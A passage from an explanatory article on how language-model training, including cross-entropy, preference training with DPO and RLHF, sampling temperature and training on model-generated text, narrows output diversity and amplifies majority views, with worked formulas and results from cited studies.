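The variance measures how much the fitted probabilities change from one training run to the next. The variance and the squared bias are never negative, so they can only push toward mode collapse. The last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call alignment, is positive when the errors mostly add probability to options that are already common, and negative when they mostly remove it from those options. Three simple cases for the four-option question show how the terms combine.

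| Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares counted from ten random respondents | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 0.438 |
| Always 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 85, 8, 5, 2 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.236 | 0.732 |

The first model is right on average, but about a third of all samples of ten people contain nobody who chose D, and a model fitted to one of those samples would never give that answer. With a thousand respondents, the variance falls to 0.0006 and the problem almost disappears. The second model's answers are too varied because it has not learned which options are common, so training error can increase variety as well as reduce it.

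The researchers fitted 10,000 small models to each of two artificial languages, whose true probabilities they knew, to see which direction is more common. Models that started from random settings were over-dispersed when they had the least data, but showed mode collapse at most data sizes. Too little data can therefore cause mode collapse, and in these experiments it usually did. Unlike the effect in the original argument, this one shrinks as the data increase.

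Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far variety can be wrong:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here C is the collision probability and the KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy loss. The proof considers pairs of answers. The chance that a pair matches can differ between group and model by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The divergence for pairs is exactly twice the divergence for single answers, so the limit is the square root of the divergence for single answers.

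For the 85/8/5/2 model, the extra loss is 0.27, so the gap can be at most 0.52. The actual gap is 0.36. The limit guarantees that variety becomes correct as the loss approaches its minimum, but it is loose. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 would require an extra loss under 0.0025. Extra loss also adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 1 after a hundred tokens, and the limit then allows any gap. The limit is therefore much more useful for multiple-choice answers than for essays.

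### Fine-tuning on real survey answers

If cross-entropy itself favoured the majority answer, further training with it on people's survey answers should make flattening worse, or at least leave it in place. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They fine-tuned the models on answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers, and they read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The table gives the median collision ratios before fine-tuning.

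| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the models began with clear mode collapse, while the fourth was already close to the human level. About 3,000 fine-tuning examples were enough to bring all twelve ratios within 10 per cent of 1, and with the largest fine-tuning sets they ended between 0.99 and 1.02. But small fine-tuning sets could do harm. The ratio for Qwen3.5-2B on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before it came back down.

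The answer distributions also improved, which matters because a model can have a correct collision ratio and still give the wrong answers. The median total variation distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76, depending on the model and survey, to between 0.06 and 0.11. The median collision ratios also stayed close to 1 for respondents whose answers were kept out of training. In a separate test on computer programs, two models began with too much variety and two with too little, and all four moved toward the human level.

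In Ziaei's experiments, fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers reduced variety further, which seems to contradict these results. For example, supervised fine-tuning lowered the spread of Qwen 3.5 9B's answers from 0.73 to 0.68 of the human spread. But Ziaei measured this at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. Even a perfect model would then answer A for every respondent whose description left the probabilities at 55/20/15/10. Ziaei also tested the models on six questions absent from the fine-tuning data, which makes the task harder.

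Sampling temperature does not explain the narrow spread of answers from Ziaei's largest model, which kept only 0.50 of the human spread and 0.51 when the temperature was raised to 1. However, its survey fine-tuning used DPO, which has a different objective from cross-entropy. Together, the two studies suggest that cross-entropy can restore variety on familiar kinds of question when there are enough real answers. It is much less certain whether this carries over to new questions.

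### Training one model on several groups

Another theory concerns what happens when developers train a single model on data from several groups. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use "bias" for a gap in prediction error between two groups, which is different from a skew in a model's outputs. They compare the gap when each group has its own model with the gap when both groups share one:

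amplification = error gap with a shared model ÷ error gap with separate models

A result above 1 means that pooling the groups has widened the gap. For example, if separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and the shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.16, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.06, so the amplification is 3.

The theory deals with ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. The researchers add a step that lets them vary the number of parameters, as a simple stand-in for the size of a neural network. Pooling could widen the gap even when the two groups were equally large and the data contained no misleading correlations. This happened mostly when the model had more parameters than training examples; with fewer, pooling usually narrowed the gap. Stopping training early or increasing the penalty kept the ratio close to 1.

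Pooling also helped in a test with a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. The researchers coloured the digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5 per cent of the red ones and 25 per cent of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A model trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because it could learn from the more accurately labelled red digits.

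The theory shows that pooling can harm one group for reasons other than its size, but it offers little support for the cross-entropy argument. Ridge regression minimises squared error and predicts a single number for each case, so it has no spread of answers to lose. It is also unclear how the results apply to language models. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and trained on trillions of tokens, which would put it in the range where pooling tends to help, but tokens of text are not much like independent training examples.

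### How temperature changes the split

A simple formula gives the amount of flattening that a low temperature causes. At temperature T, an option with probability pᵢ gets the new probability:

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability and divides the result by the sum of the squares. For option A, this is 0.3025 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.81. The table gives the results for all four options as rounded percentages.

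| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44 | 23 | 19 | 14 |
| 1 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 68 | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Near 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Argyle and colleagues generated text with GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7, which in this example would cut the share choosing D almost in half. The formula is exact for single-token answers. For longer answers, the software applies it to each token in turn, so the effect on the whole answer is harder to predict.

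In theory, sampling the 81/11/6/3 model at a temperature of 2 would restore the original split, but a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Wang and her co-authors used a temperature of 1 in their main comparison, so low-temperature sampling can't explain the flattening they found. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, the text became incoherent, and its answers were still less varied than people's by three of their four measures.

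Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. Across 14 models, they found that the models put too much probability on a few valid continuations and spread the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid tokens. Raising the temperature makes the whole tail more likely, including the invalid tokens.

### Where the argument still applies

A system loses variety when something in its training, sampling or selection rewards the single most likely answer. Cross-entropy does not by itself make models favour the majority, so developers of newer models could keep the pretraining loss and still restore variety by changing the later stages or the data.

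Researchers who choose a simulator by its accuracy can end up with one whose answers vary too little. In Ziaei's comparison, always giving the most common answer to each question would have matched the real respondent 52.6 per cent of the time, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The most accurate model reached 57.9 per cent, but its answers had only half the spread of the human ones. The base model's overall distributions were the closest to the human ones, but its accuracy was only 50.3 per cent, so anyone ranking the models by accuracy alone would have rejected it for one with less varied answers.

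## How training on human preferences magnifies majority views

Cross-entropy training rewards a model for matching the true proportions of answers, whereas preference training rewards it for producing the response a judge would choose. In theory, if a modest majority of judges prefer one answer, the model can therefore learn to give that answer almost every time.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

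Suppose developers show many raters the same two responses, y and y′, and a share p of the raters prefer y. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how often a fully trained model would then produce y.

The reward model comes first. It gives each response a score, r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers y with probability:

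e^r(y) ÷ (e^r(y) + e^r(y′))

Developers fit the scores by minimizing a log loss, which is lowest when this probability equals p. The gap between the two scores is then log(p ÷ (1 − p)), or 1.39 for an 80/20 split.

The language model is then trained to earn a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally its own earlier version. If π(y) is the new model's probability of producing y and ref(y) is the reference model's, the quantity to maximise is:

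Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ ref(y))

The second sum is the KL penalty. To find the maximum, define a candidate solution, with Z chosen so that its probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) ÷ ref(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the quantity to maximise, the reference terms cancel and leave:

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

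Only the second term depends on π. Since a KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are identical, π* is the best possible model. With two responses, e^r(y) is proportional to p, which gives the result that Slocum and colleagues derived:

π(y) ∝ ref(y) × p^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". DPO has the same optimum.

If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, this is the temperature formula with beta in place of T. Slocum and colleagues say beta usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the percentage of the time that the optimal model would produce y, given such a reference model.

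| Raters who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 98 |
| 55 | 55 | 60 | 88 | over 99.9999 |
| 60 | 60 | 69 | 98 | over 99.9999 |
| 80 | 80 | 94 | 99.9999 | over 99.9999 |

At a beta of 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The same calculation applies to the four-option question if each share is the fraction of raters who like that response best. The model then chooses option A 99.996 per cent of the time and option D about once in 25 million answers.

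These figures apply to rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten, so a published beta means little without the scale of the rewards.

### What the KL penalty does

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make the loss worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model maximising reward alone would always give the highest-scoring response, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it.

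The real difficulty is that one number controls two things. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into its parts:

−KL(π‖ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. The other term favours responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Beta multiplies both terms, so raising it to get more variety also holds the model closer to the reference. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers therefore cannot simply raise beta, because the model would stay too much like the reference, an earlier version that is worse at giving people what they want.

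*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that no response's probability falls to zero if the reference model gives every response some chance. This guarantee does little to protect a minority view, because it holds even if the view appears in only one answer in 25 million.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward maximisation itself causes the loss of variety. In their analysis, the update to each response is the difference between its reward and the average, multiplied by its current probability. Suppose two equally good responses have probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent, and a bad response has the remaining 10. Both good responses beat the average by the same amount, but the first gets twice the update, so its lead grows. They propose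 dividing each response's reward by how often that response appears among the sampled attempts. In a small grid puzzle with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled on one of them, while the modified version found all four.

### The reference model's own skew

The formula multiplies the raters' preferences by the reference model's probabilities, so a skewed reference model distorts the result even when the reward model is perfect. With a beta of 1, an even reference model would reproduce the raters' split exactly. At the same beta, if the reference model gives y 90 per cent of the time and the raters are evenly divided, the trained model still gives y 90 per cent of the time. Even if 70 per cent of the raters prefer y′, the trained model gives y 79 per cent of the time.

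Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference has almost no influence on the trained model's responses. If the reference model gives a response almost no probability, hardly any reward can make the trained model likely to produce it.

A smaller beta reduces the reference model's influence. At a beta of 0.1, a 55.5 per cent majority of raters cancels a 9-to-1 skew in the reference model, and at 0.01, 50.5 per cent is enough. In the usual range of beta, the raters' majority therefore has much more influence than the reference model, unless the reference model is extremely lopsided.

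Xiao and colleagues found signs of such lopsidedness in two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reference model often assigned one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. But a text's probability shrinks with every token, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one, and the researchers suggest length as a possible cause. An opinion's share is also the total probability of the many ways to express it, not the probability of a single text. For both reasons, a large gap between two responses is weak evidence that the model's opinions are lopsided.

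Stopping training early reduces the bias from the reference model but does not remove it. Replacing the KL penalty with a related penalty does not remove it either. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty with a reward for entropy alone, which makes the optimal probabilities match the reward model's preferences. In its simplest form, this method produced unnatural text because nothing kept the model close to ordinary language. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B.

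A second version applied the new rule only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model. It reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The reward model, however, may be a poor guide to what people prefer.

### A taste for familiar text

Variety can also fall when raters have no real disagreement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found similar effects elsewhere, such as people liking things more after repeated exposure. The paper represents the bias as an addition to the reward:

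r(y) = true quality + α log ref(y)

Here the reference model's probability stands in for how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If several responses are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the reference distribution raised to a power above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When α equals β, the effect matches a temperature of 0.5, and option A rises from 55 to 81 per cent. A slight preference for familiar wording can therefore determine which of several equally good responses the model produces most often.

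The researchers looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that people tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

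The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. At a beta of 0.1, an α of 0.57 would raise the reference distribution to the power 6.7 and give option A 99.9 per cent of the answers. But the estimate of α uses per-token average probabilities and rating-scale scores, which are not the units in the formula. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

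### Asking for several answers at once

The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The most likely answer is then a list of different jokes, whereas the most likely answer to a request for one joke is the most typical joke. The table compares this method with a direct request and with a request for a plain list. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when responses differ more in meaning.

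| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the probabilities account for less than 4 of the 32.5 extra points. Human judges also rated the lists with probabilities as the most varied on all three tasks, although for jokes the difference from a plain list was small. The method lowered quality in smaller models.

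*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. It measured the share of valid answers that models found when asked simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o found 92.8 per cent when asked for all the valid answers and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling, finding 93.8 per cent instead of 92.4 per cent.

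Still, these results show that much of the variety survives post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. Someone who asks for one answer at a time sees much less variety than the same model can produce.

### Preferring a response is different from holding an opinion

The p in the formula is the share of raters who prefer a response, which may have little to do with how many people hold the opinion it expresses. A rater who wants lower taxes might prefer a thoughtful argument for a higher minimum wage to a careless one for tax cuts. If raters judged only the writing and both responses were equally well written, p would be 50 per cent whatever the raters' politics, and preference training would leave the reference model's split unchanged.

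Slocum and colleagues overstate the effect in one example, where they argue that if people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal model would choose one of them nearly all the time. By their own formula, an exactly even preference changes nothing, and at a beta of 0.1 a 51/49 preference becomes only 60/40. A slight preference would have the effect they describe only if beta were very small.

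With more than two options, the response that training favours need not be the most common first choice. Skobelev and colleagues note that when raters use different criteria, fitting a single reward model amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank three responses A, C, B and 35 per cent rank them B, C, A. The remaining 25 per cent put C first and are evenly split on the other two. C has the fewest first choices, but it beats A in 60 per cent of comparisons and B in 65 per cent, so it would earn the highest reward. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often and beta is 0.1, the optimal model would give C more than 98 per cent of the time. In this case, training magnifies a compromise that only a quarter of raters rank first, though none rank it last.

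Some magnification is also useful. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. If one response is better but raters misjudge it a fifth of the time, a model that matched their 80/20 split would give the worse response a fifth of the time. Favouring the majority corrects such mistakes, as a vote does. But the reward model gets the same 80/20 split whether the minority has made a mistake or has different values.

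### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real models may never reach. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured what happens in practice by comparing 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model. All of them came from the same base model, through three lines of training:

- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer.
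- Instruct models answer directly.
- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

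| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Preference training was not the main cause of the lost variety in either of the first two model lines, Think and Instruct. In Think, fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety, and DPO removed another 4 points. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 of the 66 points lost. Responses became less varied in meaning, while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so.

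Karouzos and colleagues link the pattern to the fine-tuning data. Two other models wrote all of the roughly 2.3 million examples used to fine-tune Think, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model, so diversity first fell to 38 per cent of the base level and then rose to 62 per cent with the broader data. The rise suggests that the mix of examples matters, though retraining may also have contributed. By the end of training, the two lines had retained similar amounts of diversity, so the broader data affected when the loss occurred more than its final size.

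The results do not rule out a larger role for preference training. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had already undergone post-training, so Olmo 3 may have picked up some of its effects through those examples. The DPO losses also do not directly measure the influence of human majorities, because a GPT model judged some of Instruct's preference pairs.

The RL-Zero models are the clearest evidence that real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum. They were trained without a KL penalty, so full optimisation would have left only their highest-scoring responses, but they kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity. They also improved much less than Instruct and Think. They correctly answered 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 80 per cent for Instruct and 93 per cent for Think. Another language model judged their stories about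 as good as the base model's, but chose those of Instruct and Think over the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 per cent of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. The share remaining was 38 per cent on a second programming test, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Questions of opinion have no answer key, so this check cannot measure how much of their narrowing is harmless.

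The Think model lost 78 per cent of its diversity on PRISM, a dataset for testing whether models impose one perspective on contested topics. It did not necessarily lose the same share of its viewpoints, because its answers still tended to conflict with one another in a separate test for contradictions. Those conflicts could reflect different positions or simple inconsistency. The Instruct model's answers conflicted less, so it may have lost more viewpoints than Think, even though the two models retained similar diversity overall.

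Preventing Think from writing out its reasoning made it less accurate but did not restore its variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the problem on their own. That conclusion goes beyond their experiment, which did not test asking for several answers at once.

### Colours, animals and politicians

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* whether preference training makes simulated people think more alike. They paired five models that had received preference training with five that had not, all with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, the two models shared a base model but had not necessarily received the same fine-tuning.

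In the first task, 150 simulated people twice named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. The second answer shows whether people in a group have different associations or share the same ones and vary only at random. If they share the same ones, two people's answers differ about as much as two answers from one person. Real people differed more from one another than from themselves, scoring 15.82 on a measure of this difference, and every model scored lower.

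Preference training lowered the score by an estimated 0.495 points. The effect was statistically clear but tiny compared with the human score, so most of the gap between models and people has another explanation. The two Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature, because the one with preference training was no less varied than the one without it.

A second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. The estimate for people averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the estimate for models by 0.079, and most models did not reproduce people's greater disagreement about politicians than about animals. Across the two tasks, adding unrelated or scrambled text to the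 prompt increased variety more than giving the model a persona did, which suggests that some of the extra variety was noise.

The study provides little evidence about human preferences because four of the five model pairs used preferences generated by AI. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, but the base model gave too many invalid answers in both tasks to allow a comparison. Skobelev and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of a model's responses when it followed instructions.

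### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate strengths. One number, alpha, rewards entropy, and beta now controls only how closely the model follows the reference. This alpha is unrelated to the one for typicality bias. The optimal model becomes:

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

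When alpha equals beta, this is ordinary preference training. When alpha is 1, the raters' shares enter the formula unchanged, so an 80/20 preference stays 80/20 if the reference model gives both options equal probability.

The formula also shows why more variety can reduce quality. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1, the reference model's probabilities are raised to the power 0.1. A nonsensical response that is a million times less likely than a sensible one under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward model also gives it a lower score.

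In tests on a Mistral chat model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better balance of quality and variety than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. It also beat more careful ways of sampling from the DPO model on six of the nine. Its quality eventually declined too, but its output never became mostly nonsense, whereas the DPO model's did at high temperature.

The effect on mathematics depended on problem difficulty and the number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by models trained with DPO or Soft Preference Learning, with alpha set to 1.1 times beta.

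| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| Hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Trying different approaches helps when a problem is hard and many attempts are possible, but it wastes attempts when the usual approach works. The advantage on hard GSM8K problems also disappeared with a sampling rule that discards very unlikely tokens.

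A setting that helps with mathematics does almost nothing to preserve minority opinions. With beta at 0.1 and alpha at 1.1 times beta, an 80/20 split among raters still becomes a 99.9997 per cent preference for the majority view. Raising alpha to twice beta lowers that only to 99.9 per cent. Preserving the raters' split would require an alpha about ten times beta, well above the level at which the researchers found the method worked best.

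They also had the models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. With alpha at twice beta, the responses covered a wider range of agreement and disagreement than DPO's and stayed mostly coherent. The test did not compare this range with people's opinions, so it does not show whether the responses became more representative.

Developers can also keep the usual objective and choose the preference pairs differently. Lanchantin and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to invent people, and it named more than 10 per cent of them Astrid. Ordinary DPO made the results even less varied, even though the reward treated every correctly formatted person as equally good. The researchers then trained the model to prefer rare but acceptable responses over common ones. The names, birthplaces and occupations became up to 30 per cent more varied than the original model's, with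 no loss of quality. But the scores count how many different attributes appear, so a model could score well while inventing a population unlike any real one.

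## How skews grow when models are trained on model output

A skew can outlast the model that produced it, because later models learn from that model's outputs. Developers add model-written text to training sets on purpose, as the Allen Institute did when it fine-tuned Olmo 3. People also post such text online, where developers later collect it along with human writing. If each model enlarges the skew a little, the increases compound from one model to the next.

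### The same loop with and without sharpening

Suppose 1,000 stories written by people each feature one engineer, and 60 per cent of the engineers are men. A developer trains a model on the stories, has it write 1,000 new ones, trains the next model on those alone, and repeats the process. Assume for simplicity that every model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly.

At a temperature of 1, the expected share of men stays the same, though the actual share varies by chance from round to round. At a temperature of 0.9, each round also raises the odds that an engineer is a man to the power 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After n rounds, the odds are (60/40) to the power 1.11ⁿ. The table gives the percentage of engineers who are men. The third column is the standard deviation across many repetitions of the loop, in percentage points, and the last column leaves out chance variation.

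| Round | Temperature 1, average | Temperature 1, typical deviation | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 | 61 |
| 5 | 60 | 3.5 | 67 |
| 10 | 60 | 4.9 | 76 |
| 20 | 60 | 6.9 | 97 |

Larger collections almost eliminate the chance variation. With a million stories per round, the typical deviation after 20 rounds is only 0.2 points. But larger collections don't reduce the sharpening, which always favours the group already ahead and starts from a bigger lead each round. The growth is easy to miss early on because the first round adds only about one point.

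### Model collapse

Chance does more lasting damage to rare content. A view that appears in one story in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next thousand. If it is absent, later models cannot learn it from those stories. Model collapse is the general loss of quality and rare content when models train repeatedly on synthetic text.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tracked which features of language disappear first. They ran two models with 7 billion parameters through ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. In the Llama 2 model's text, the rarest quarter of sentence types kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7 per cent. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation,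 but the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so sharpening probably contributed to these losses.

Model collapse and bias amplification need separate measures because either can occur without the other. Generated text can stay fluent while the engineers it describes become almost all men. It can also turn to nonsense without becoming more skewed towards either gender.

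### Why sampling is more stable than beam search

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an early theory of these loops. In one example, a dataset contains photographs of female health workers, 67 per cent of them nurses and the rest doctors, and the photographs give no clue to the person's job. A program that always chooses the likelier label calls every new photograph a nurse. If the dataset doubles in size this way, the share of nurses rises to 83 per cent. A program that samples labels in proportion to their frequency in the dataset leaves the share at 67 per cent.

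In their general model, each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model to the existing data. They call a training method uniformly faithful, with error δ, if the bias of the resulting model stays within δ of the bias in its training data. They prove that, if this error does not grow with the size of the dataset, the model's bias can never differ from the bias in the human data by more than:

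δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Fresh human data therefore limit the compounding. In the engineer example at a temperature of 0.9, if new human stories make up half of every training set, the model's output settles at about 62 per cent men instead of heading toward 100. If they make up only a tenth, it settles at about 84 per cent.

The limit is useful only when δ is small. In one experiment, women made up 70 per cent of the people in photographs of activities associated with women, but the first model labelled 90 per cent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, that share was 97 per cent when models supplied four-fifths of the new labels and 95 per cent when they supplied half. For activities associated with men, the labels also shifted toward men.

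For text, the size of the error depends on how the software chooses words. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns one of the most probable complete texts, so it resembles always choosing "nurse". Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens, in this case those that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. It excludes the least likely tokens but preserves the proportions among the rest.

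Taori and Hashimoto compared the two methods by repeatedly fine-tuning OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with four-fifths of the new text coming from the model. The average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. Among the human sentences, 23 per cent were toxic. The model's share stayed at 14.5 per cent with nucleus sampling but fell to 11.5 per cent with beam search. Beam search favoured the non-toxic majority, so in this case the drift made the text more pleasant by moving it further from the human rate.

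### Political slant in GPT-2

In the first version of *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a political skew would grow even when the human data were balanced. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated synthetic versions of the articles by continuing each block of 64 tokens, and the researchers trained the next generation on the result. They used a separate classifier to measure the slant of each synthetic article.

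Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's articles were 46.8 per cent right-leaning, 47.9 per cent centrist and about 5 per cent left-leaning. After fine-tuning on the balanced human articles, 54.5 per cent were right-leaning when the software always chose the most likely token. The right-leaning share then grew over later generations, whether the software used this method, beam search or nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling did not prevent the drift, which is a reason not to rely on sampling alone, but this loop also had no fresh human text, unlike the one Taori and Hashimoto studied.

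The later generations are weaker evidence because their text had deteriorated badly. One tenth-generation article is mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier gave it a 58 per cent probability of being right-leaning. A classifier trained on real journalism may not measure anything political in such text.

The researchers also tested three remedies for the drift. Overfitting the model to its training data, which Taori and Hashimoto had proposed, helped only in early generations and made the text worse. In the 2024 version, keeping 10 per cent of the human articles in every round and keeping all earlier training data each prevented the decline in quality and reduced the political bias. That version warned, however, that keeping the original data might fail if those data were themselves biased. The published version (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes instead that bias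 amplification persists even when the remedies reduce model collapse.

Wang and colleagues also use a simulation to show that a skew can grow without sampling error. The simulation starts with a "pretrained" curve whose average is 0.6, then fits new data whose average is 0.5, giving more weight to values that were likely under the earlier curve. If the weight equals the height of the earlier curve, the average is 0.571 after the first fit and rises to 0.583 and 0.591 in the next two rounds. Each of those later rounds squares the curve, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The simulation confirms that sharpening compounds, but not that ordinary fine-tuning sharpens this strongly.

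### Gaps that widen before quality falls

A skew in what a model writes may also affect how well it serves different people. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for five rounds of further training.

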